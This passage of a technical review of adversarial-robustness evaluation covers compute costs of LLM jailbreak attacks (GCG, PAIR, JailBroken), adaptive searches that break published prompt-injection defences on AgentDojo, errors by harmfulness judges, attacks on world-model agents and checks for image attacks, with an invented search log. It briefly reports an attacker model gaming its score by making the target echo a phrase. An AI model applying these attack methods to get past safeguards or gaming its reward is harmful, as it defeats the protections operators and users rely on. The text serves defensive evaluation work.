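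JailBroken: 4 (response) + 32 (judge) = 36

GCG: 210 (candidates and gradient) + 4 (response) + 32 (judge) = 246

If JailBroken and GCG both succeed on every request at the first step, each has a 100% success rate, but GCG uses almost seven times as much compute. The judge accounts for most of JailBroken's compute. An attacker who can recognise a useful answer without a judge would need 4 TFLOPs for JailBroken and 214 for GCG, more than 50 times as much.

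The experiments covered ten models and two sets of harmful requests, with at most ten steps per request. These are results for seven of the models on HarmBench, the larger set, with 200 requests. Each cell gives the success rate after ten steps, then the average TFLOPs per request needed to reach 50% success:

| Model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3 8B, base | 100%, 59 | 100%, 11 | 100%, 9 |
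| Tulu3 8B, SFT | 31%, never | 42%, never | 50%, 52 |
| Tulu3 8B, DPO | 52%, 521 | 75%, 80 | 67%, 41 |
| Tulu3 8B, RLVR | 54%, 504 | 79%, 72 | 90%, 26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73%, 400 | 97%, 39 | 94%, 23 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36%, never | 98%, 31 | 86%, 21 |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 67%, 189 | 75%, 45 | 83%, 25 |

On the base model, which has had no safety training, the three attacks had equal success rates, but GCG needed 6.4 times as much computation as JailBroken to reach a 50% success rate, close to the ratio calculated above. The computation totals are about a quarter of what the formulas give with the paper's average lengths, so the ratios are safer to use than the absolute figures.

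The Tulu3 rows show one model after successive stages of training. It was most resistant after supervised fine-tuning on example answers (SFT), and became easier to attack after training on preferences (DPO) and on answers that a program can check (RLVR). Larger size helped mainly against GCG. Between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion versions of Qwen2.5, the computation needed for 50% success rose twentyfold for GCG and 2.8-fold for JailBroken. Part of GCG's increase comes from the computation per step rather than from greater resistance, since a single GCG step takes about five times as much computation on the larger model, according to the formulas used to estimate it.

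SafeRL, a version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training, looks weaker than the original when attacked with GCG but stronger when attacked with PAIR or JailBroken. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that its training on natural-language attacks did not prepare it for GCG's odd strings of tokens. But GCG ran for only ten steps of 128 candidates, or 0.5% of the candidates in the settings that Nasr and colleagues describe, so its 36% success rate on the original model is weak evidence of resistance. A full run on an 8-billion-parameter model would take around 410,000 TFLOPs for each request, which is enough computation for more than 11,000 attempts with JailBroken.

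### What FLOPs leave out

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that FLOPs convert into time, energy or money by a factor that depends on the hardware or the contract. But that factor can also differ between attacks, because GCG can evaluate its candidates in parallel, while PAIR has to wait for each response before it writes the next prompt. Commercial providers charge by the token and often don't publish their models' sizes, so an outside evaluator may be able to measure only the money spent. Providers may also stop the evaluation. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) left out commercial models partly because sending harmful requests often got accounts suspended.

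FLOP counts include almost none of the human effort behind an attack. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the contestants' work would add only the model responses they triggered to a FLOP count. *Risk Under Pressure* also counts only the compute used to run a finished attack. It leaves out the runs used to choose the templates, the attacker model or the number of candidates, which may be most of the compute for a tuned attack.

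### Starting from settings that worked elsewhere

Reusing results from earlier evaluations can reduce the computation needed for tuning. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does this for world-model agents, which learn to predict how their environment will respond and use those predictions to choose actions. These agents play Atari games or control simulated robots, and the attack alters the images they receive. Although they don't use language, testing each attack configuration on them also takes a lot of computation, because it requires running whole episodes of a game under attack.

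WMAttack searches over the type of attack (such as APGD, FAB or Square Attack), the number of steps and restarts, the radius, and a rule for spending more effort at some moments of the game than others. Before the search, it records the agent's behavior without an attack, including its internal states, predictions, actions and rewards, and compresses this record into a summary. It then finds the tasks with the most similar summaries and starts the search with the configurations that worked best on them, plus some from a general list.

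The search then proceeds in rounds. A small language model helps propose a batch of configurations, WMAttack tests each on a few episodes, and it retests the most promising on more. The next batch contains variations on the best results, with changes to the steps, restarts or radius that the feedback suggests. If a share p of the proposals are good, a batch of b contains at least one good configuration with probability

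1 − (1 − p)ᵇ

With p = 5% and batches of four, this is 19%. If the warm start raises p to 20%, it becomes 59%. The formula assumes that similar agents have similar weaknesses. If they don't, the warm start wastes the first batches.

Guo and colleagues compared WMAttack with random search and with an adaptation of Claudini, a system in which a language model proposes attacks and revises them from feedback. The measure is the share of its normal reward that the agent loses, which can exceed 1 when rewards become negative. These are averages for an agent called DreamerV3:

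| Tasks | Random search | Claudini-style | WMAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Atari games | 0.446 | 0.497 | 1.034 |
| 20 control tasks | 0.352 | 0.319 | 0.682 |

WMAttack had the largest drop on 24 of the games and 18 of the control tasks. One game, PrivateEye, had a drop of 7.1, and without it the Atari averages are 0.79 for WMAttack and about 0.42 for each baseline. The advantage is still large, but WMAttack also ran longer than the baselines. It took 106 minutes on Atari, compared with their 73 and 77, and about twice as long as they did on the control tasks.

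A more serious problem is that the search also tunes the radius. In 14 of the 26 games, the winning configuration used a radius of at least 20/255, the stated maximum, and in six of those it exceeded that maximum. Some of the gain on Atari may therefore come from larger perturbations. On the control tasks every winner used 10/255, but Guo and colleagues don't list the radii selected for the baselines, so we can't compare the attacks at equal radius there either.

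The warm start's contribution is also unclear. In a separate test on Atari, the full method reached a drop of 0.665, and a version with neither the warm start nor the feedback reached 0.615. A version with only the feedback did much worse, at 0.349. None of these figures matches the 1.034 in the main results.

WMAttack maximises a score that rewards changed actions and penalises running time and variability, so it doesn't always choose the most damaging attack. In the game Alien, it chose a configuration with a drop of 0.671 over one with a drop of 0.722.

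### Language-model defences under stronger attacks

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Attack success rates against most of these defences had been near zero in the original evaluations, which mostly used fixed lists of known attacks or generic attacks with little computation. For each defence, they chose an attack from four types: gradient attacks, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search and human attackers. Success rates exceeded 90% against most of the defences.

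The reinforcement-learning attack gives an attacker model a description of the defence, then trains it on the scores its prompts receive. The evolutionary search keeps a pool of earlier attempts. An attacker model uses them to write eight new ones at a time, and a critic model scores the results from 1 to 10. The search needs these graded scores because a record of only success or failure would not show whether failed attempts were getting closer to success.

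They ran the search on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools such as a messaging service while an attacker tries to redirect it. Each search could make up to 800 attempts. For two of the four models tested, the success rates of AgentDojo's fixed attack and of the search were:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed | Search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
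| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini the fixed attack always failed, even without a defence, so it could not show whether any defence helped. Spotlighting, which uses special delimiters to tell the model which text to trust, lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. That drop is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that such defences add no robustness. It probably isn't due to chance in the choice of the 80 scenarios, but each scenario got only one search, and results varied a lot between runs.

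Nasr and colleagues believe that more searches per scenario would also break GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts, so fresh starts would probably help more than longer runs, as they did for image attacks. Nasr and colleagues also did not tune the search's own hyperparameters.

The search also succeeded more often when the attacker model was given details of the defence. The MELON defence runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without these details and in 95% with them.

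In each of the 29 combinations of scenario, defence and model that both the human contestants and the search attacked, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people resemble hundreds of restarts. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%, and two others did worse than the search.

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computation because they want to know whether a defence works at all. In their view, a defence that can be broken in a day on a GPU cluster isn't secure. Ehghaghi and colleagues think that making attacks require more resources can deter realistic attackers, even if the attacks eventually succeed. The disagreement matters little for most of these defences, since successful searches took a median of 13 to 110 attempts. A FLOP total isn't available because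 the size of the attacker model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is not public.

The results don't extend to every kind of defence. Nasr and colleagues skipped defences in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text, because injected text can't change the plan and the attack would have failed in most of their scenarios. Such defences suit only some tasks. The filters they tested reduced the agent's performance on ordinary tasks. With PIGuard, the most resistant filter on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of these tasks that the agent completed fell from 74% to 39%.

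### Judge errors under repeated search

Anyone can confirm an image classifier's mistake by running the classifier again, but a jailbreak usually counts as successful because another model judged the response harmful. If that judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one recorded success even if every response is harmless. Best-of-N, a common attack, can try 10,000 small random variations of a prompt per request.

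Schwinn and colleagues asked people to label responses that five attacks had elicited from four models, and compared the labels with four judges' verdicts. On equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges often did little better than guessing. Another judge had already flagged all the responses, which excluded the obvious refusals that any judge would get right. The result therefore understates how accurate judges are overall, but it is a good guide to their accuracy on the responses that a search counts as successes and stops at.

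To correct for this, Schwinn and colleagues multiply the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also consider harmful. For example, an attack with 90% recorded success and 30% precision has a corrected rate of 27%, which puts it below an attack with 60% success and 80% precision, whose corrected rate is 48%. In one of their comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest recorded success rate and the lowest corrected one. Precision depends on both the attack and the target, so an evaluator has to estimate it from human labels for each combination.

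They also recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. At 30% precision, five flagged responses would include at least one harmful one 83% of the time if the errors were independent. On some requests, however, almost all the judges made the same mistake, which also limits the value of adding more judges.

Searching over configurations makes the problem worse, because the search favours configurations whose responses the judge wrongly flags as harmful. Suppose ten configurations never produce harmful content, and the judge wrongly flags between 1% and 10% of their responses. The search will tend to pick the configuration with the 10% rate. Generating new responses, the remedy for a randomised defence, doesn't help here because the judge will keep making the same mistake. People need to read a sample of the winning configuration's flagged responses.

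Nasr and colleagues saw an attacker model exploit its score in this way. It learned that repeating a phrase many times made the target likely to echo it, which earned a high score without showing a real weakness, so they checked all their attacks by hand. *Risk Under Pressure* includes a similar error. PAIR's attacker model rewrote a request about illegal downloads until it was about sharing open-source software. The judge was given only the rewritten request, and it marked the harmless answer as unsafe.

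Judges also miss harmful responses. The one in *Risk Under Pressure* read only the first 1,500 characters of each response, and when the software could not interpret a verdict, it recorded the response as safe. Because judges make errors in both directions, the success rate they produce is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true rate. Agents are easier to evaluate when a program can check what they did, such as whether an email went to the attacker. AgentDojo works this way, though Nasr and colleagues still needed people to settle appeals when its automatic check failed.

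## Checking the search and wording the claim

Checking an attack takes far less computation than searching over its configurations, so it makes sense to start before the search. Pintor and colleagues developed six automatic tests for attacks on images and other inputs, which they call indicators of attack failure. Each one detects a known fault in gradient-based attacks and points to a fix:

| Indicator | Condition that triggers it | Fix |
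|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | use a differentiable approximation in the backward pass |
| Unstable predictions | the loss differs by 10% or more, on average, between the image and 100 random neighbours | average the loss over many random perturbations |
| Silent success | the attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that is not one | return the best image found |
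| Incomplete optimisation | the last ten iterations account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | change the step size or add iterations |
| Transfer failure | the image fools a substitute model but not the defended one | include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | the attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | change the loss |

Silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure show up in the records of the main attack. The other three tests need extra queries, but only on about ten images. If the unconstrained attack uses 100 steps of PGD, these tests take about 3,000 queries, compared with 200,000 for the same attack on 1,000 images.

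### Before the search

The evaluator should first confirm that the gradients are usable. If a defence compresses each image as a JPEG, for example, the gradient can't pass through the compression. The attack can compress the image in the forward pass and skip the compression in the backward pass, which works because the compressed image is close to the original.

Unstable predictions are easy to recognise from the average change in the loss. Pintor and colleagues found that it was 41% for k-Winners-Take-All and 100%, the measure's maximum, for a defence that transforms its inputs at random, but at most about 3% for the other seven models they tested. If a defence is randomised, Carlini and colleagues also suggest fixing the randomness to a single value and attacking again. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty.

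The next check is to remove the limit on the perturbation, or make the radius very large. Robust accuracy should fall to zero, because the attacker could replace the image with one from another class. Even at an L∞ radius of 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the attacker can turn every image solid grey. The classifier then gives them all the same label, which is right for only 10% of images if there are ten equally common classes. Tramèr and colleagues found a paper that reported nearly 40% accuracy at this radius. Their attack reduced the defence's accuracy to 5% at a radius of 0.031.

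If the unlimited attack fails on some images, the evaluator should change the loss before sweeping any weights. One defence trained its classifier to produce outputs close to a fixed target vector for each class. Tramèr and colleagues used the distance to those vectors as the attack loss instead of cross-entropy, and accuracy fell below 0.5% at a radius of 0.031.

### After the first runs

Some attacks find an adversarial example but return a later image that doesn't fool the model. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last image instead of the best one. When they re-ran the original attack on the randomly transformed inputs, it failed to return an adversarial example it had already found on 33% of images. Saving the best image at every iteration fixes the problem without changing the attack's settings.

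An attack that is still improving when it stops needs more iterations or larger steps. The test for incomplete optimisation detects this problem in an attack on the one-pixel classifier from earlier. With c = 0.01 and a step size of 0.0001, the loss falls by almost the same tiny amount at each of 100 iterations, so the last ten account for about 10% of the total decrease, well above the 1% threshold. But the test would miss an attack stuck on a flat region from the start, because its loss never changes. Checking for zero gradients and running the attack without a limit can catch this case.

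A more direct test of convergence is to double the number of iterations and count how many more images the attack breaks. If robust accuracy falls noticeably, the evaluator should double the iterations again. Carlini and colleagues say that attacks with full access to a model generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 iterations on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at an L∞ radius of 8/255, though they also cite a case that needed a million. Few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000, so the threat model is seldom a good reason for a short run.

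### How much the fixes changed

Pintor and colleagues applied their tests and fixes to seven published defences, using 100 images for each. The table also gives the lower accuracy from two standard APGD attacks, one with cross-entropy and one with the DLR loss:

| Defence | Main fault in the original attack | Original | APGD | After fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | zero gradients | 95% | 0% | 1% |
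| k-Winners-Take-All | unstable loss | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | unstable loss | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | only ten steps | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector based on local stability | poorly scaled steps | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | attack on a substitute model | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | poorly scaled steps | 75% | 2% | 3% |

The fixes lowered measured robust accuracy by 32 to 94 percentage points. APGD did about as well on four defences without any manual work, but only because the table uses whichever of its two losses gave the stronger attack. Cross-entropy left 99% accuracy on distillation and 3% on the detector based on local stability, while DLR left 0% and 68%, respectively. The three defences on which APGD did clearly worse have unstable losses or a component that blocks the gradient.

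Pintor and colleagues already knew that six of the seven original evaluations were wrong, so these results are weak evidence of how often the tests would catch an unknown fault. The result on deep neural rejection is stronger evidence, because nobody had broken that defense before. The tests produced no warnings on two sound evaluations, which is reassuring, but two evaluations are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

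Warnings that remain after an attack has been fixed can suggest that the measured robust accuracy is still too high. On k-Winners-Take-All, the fixed attack left 9% robust accuracy, but some images still triggered the tests for incomplete optimisation and unconstrained failure. Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the robust accuracy of a network with this defence to 0.16%, using ten times as many random perturbations to smooth the gradient.

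The unconstrained test also failed on at least two of ten images for each of six other models, five of them from RobustBench. Pintor and colleagues conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. That conclusion seems too strong for adversarially trained models, because later attacks have usually lowered AutoAttack's figures for such models by less than a point. A failure on this test is a good reason to try another loss, but it does not show how far the reported accuracy is from the true accuracy.

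### After the search

After the search, the evaluator should extend the range of any setting whose best value lies at the edge, as β's did in the MagNet sweep. They should also vary the other settings again across the extended range, since the best values may depend on each other. A range does not need extending past a natural limit, such as β = 0.

Doubling the number of trials shows whether the search has levelled off. In a random search, the second half of the trials has an even chance of beating the best result from the first half, so an improvement is a warning only if it is large. A drop of 0.1 points in robust accuracy rarely affects a conclusion, but a drop of 3 points means the search should continue.

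The last check is to run an attack that uses no gradients, such as Square Attack, on the images that survived the gradient-based attack. It should break very few of them, because it has less information to work with. If it breaks many, Carlini and colleagues recommend looking for a common feature among those images and repairing the gradient-based attack. Comparing average success rates isn't enough, since the gradient-free attack may do worse overall and still break images that the gradient-based one missed.

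Gradient-free attacks can also fail, especially on randomised models. Score-based attacks may also fail if the defence rounds or hides the model's scores. An attack that needs only the predicted label avoids this second problem but takes many more queries. Random noise is a simpler alternative. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image. If any of them succeeds, the main attack can be improved.

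### An invented search log

In this invented example, a team tests a CIFAR-10 classifier paired with a detector, at an L2 radius of 1.0. Without an attack, the system correctly labels and accepts 200 of 250 random test images, an accuracy of 80%. The team attacks those 200 with EAD, adding a detector term with a fixed weight to the loss. Each configuration uses nine search steps of 1,000 iterations, or 18,000 queries per image. An image counts as broken if any configuration finds a perturbation within the radius that makes the classifier mislabel the image while the detector accepts it.

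| Step | Configurations | Broken by best new one | Broken so far | Robust accuracy | Total queries, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No radius limit, ten images | 1 | all 10 | – | – | 0.2 |
| κ = 0, 10, 20 with β = 0, 0.001, 0.01 | 9 | 44 | 48 | 60.8% | 32.6 |
| Extend to κ = 30 and β = 0.03 | 3 | 60 | 64 | 54.4% | 43.4 |
| Extend to κ = 40 and β = 0.1 | 3 | 57 | 68 | 52.8% | 54.2 |
| Double the iterations at κ = 30, β = 0.03 | 1 | 61 | 69 | 52.4% | 61.4 |
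| Four nearby values of κ and β | 4 | 61 | 70 | 52.0% | 75.8 |
| Square Attack on the 130 survivors | 1 | 0 | 70 | 52.0% | 76.4 |

In the first grid, with β = 0.01, the attack broke 12 images at κ = 0, 27 at κ = 10 and 44 at κ = 20. At κ = 20, raising β from 0.001 to 0.01 increased the number of broken images from 31 to 44. The best configuration was at the upper edge of both ranges, so the team extended them.

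The first extension took 10.8 million queries and lowered robust accuracy by 6.4 points. The best configuration, κ = 30 and β = 0.03, was again at the upper edge of both ranges. It was still the best after the second extension, which left it with tested values on every side. Doubling the iterations and trying nearby values took another 21.6 million queries and broke only two more images. With 250 images, the sampling error is about 3 points, so the team would gain more from testing more images or a different kind of attack than from a finer sweep.

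### What the report should state

"The model is 52% robust" leaves out everything a reader needs to interpret the number. A claim based on the log could read:

> At an L2 radius of 1.0, robust accuracy is at most 52% on 250 random CIFAR-10 test images. Twenty configurations of EAD with a detector term, plus one run of Square Attack, left 130 images unbroken after 76 million queries. Accuracy without an attack is 80%.

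"At most" is necessary because a failed attack gives only an upper bound. The rest of the report should contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the search:

| What to state | In the invented example |
|---|---|
| Goal and attacker's knowledge | any wrong label that escapes the detector; attacker knows the defence |
| Parameters searched, with ranges | κ from 0 to 40, β from 0 to 0.1 |
| Parameters held fixed | detector weight, step size, EAD's decision rule, nine search steps |
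| Search method | grid, extended twice, then four nearby configurations |
| Selection rule | none; a success by any configuration counts |
| Inputs | 250 random test images, with no separate tuning set |
| Restarts | none |
| Code | library, version and any changes |
| Total cost | 76.4 million queries, including the search |
| Robust accuracy by cost | 60.8% at 32.6 million, 54.4% at 43.4 million, 52.0% at 75.8 million |

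The table also shows gaps in the evaluation. The team never tried random starting points. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking at least once whether random starts change the result, and they say that ten or more work well. The team also never varied the detector weight, which can determine whether an attack succeeds.

Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to report every hyperparameter and how they chose it, because this shows how far they adapted the attack to the defence. They prefer a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks to a long one of similar, untuned attacks. A defence with a detector also needs a curve showing how accuracy on ordinary images changes with the rejection threshold, because a detector could otherwise look robust simply by rejecting nearly everything.

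Releasing the code and the trained model also matters. Carlini and colleagues mention a re-evaluation of several defences in which rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them. Reporting the attack's library and version is just as important. Cinà and colleagues found implementations that crashed or mishandled class labels, as well as differences in strength between versions of APGD.

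Reporting robust accuracy at several query counts shows whether it was still falling when the search stopped. Scionis and colleagues did this for their attack ensembles. For one CIFAR-10 model at an L1 radius of 12, robust accuracy was 7.0% after 4,000 queries per image, 4.9% after 8,000 and 4.4% after 12,000. For another model at an L∞ radius of 8/255, it was 67.8% at all three. The first model's accuracy might well fall further with more queries, which a single figure at 12,000 would not have shown.

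*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing language models, records queries, elapsed time and FLOPs. It separates the compute used to find an attack prompt from the compute used to sample responses. Best-of-N uses little compute on the prompt and a lot on sampling, while GCG does the opposite, so a combined total would hide the difference. The toolbox counts only forward passes as queries, so a report should also define what counts as a query.

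### Small budgets and default settings

A group with little compute can still show that a defence is weak. It can also publish an upper bound on robust accuracy from a short search, provided it states how much compute it used and runs the quick checks. For example, it could write that 100 steps of APGD with two losses left 58% accuracy on 200 images at 8/255, and that doubling the steps broke one more image. It shouldn't claim that its defence is more robust than one that other researchers have attacked far more heavily. If it releases the model, groups with more compute can continue the search.

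A paper that used only default settings also gives a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but readers can't tell how loose it is. A standard correction would not work, because the gap varies too much. The attacks that Yao and colleagues found by searching lowered robust accuracy by 50.8 points more than AutoAttack did on one defence, but made little difference on most. The type of defence is a better guide to how loose the bound is. Default AutoAttack is usually adequate for an ordinary adversarially trained classifier. If the defence has a detector, random components or an unusual loss, readers should treat its robustness as unknown until someone tunes an attack against it. When the model is public, running the attack on 100 images with twice the iterations is a quick way to look for a serious problem.

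### Levelling off and certified bounds

When robust accuracy levels off, more searching of the same kind is unlikely to help much, but a different kind of attack may still lower it. Scionis and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model trained against L1, L2 and L∞ perturbations. Their L∞ attack ensembles left it with 36.0% accuracy at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, while AutoAttack reached 35.5% with about 3,600 queries. The gap is only five images in 1,000, but the flat curve did not reveal it.

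The gap can be much larger when the search leaves out an important setting. In the invented example, suppose another team raises the detector weight and breaks 40 more images. Robust accuracy then falls from 52% to 36%, even though the results of the first team's sweep over κ and β had levelled off.

Only a proof can rule out stronger attacks, and a certification method can sometimes provide one for individual images. Suppose a certificate for the first team's classifier proves that no perturbation within the radius causes a wrong label for 75 of the 130 images that survived the attack. True robust accuracy on the 250 images is then between 30% and 52%, and only the other 55 survivors need further attacks. If an attack later breaks a certified image, either the certificate or the attack code contains an error.

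Whether these bounds are enough depends on the robust accuracy the system needs. If it must reach 25% at this radius, it passes on these images under any attack, and if it must reach 60%, it fails. A 40% requirement remains undecided until a better attack or a tighter certificate narrows the range.

For many models, however, certified bounds are too loose to help. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that the best uncertified defences often had estimated robustness orders of magnitude higher than any that could be proved. A certificate also covers only the images and the kind of perturbation it was computed for, so it doesn't apply to a new photograph or a rotated one.
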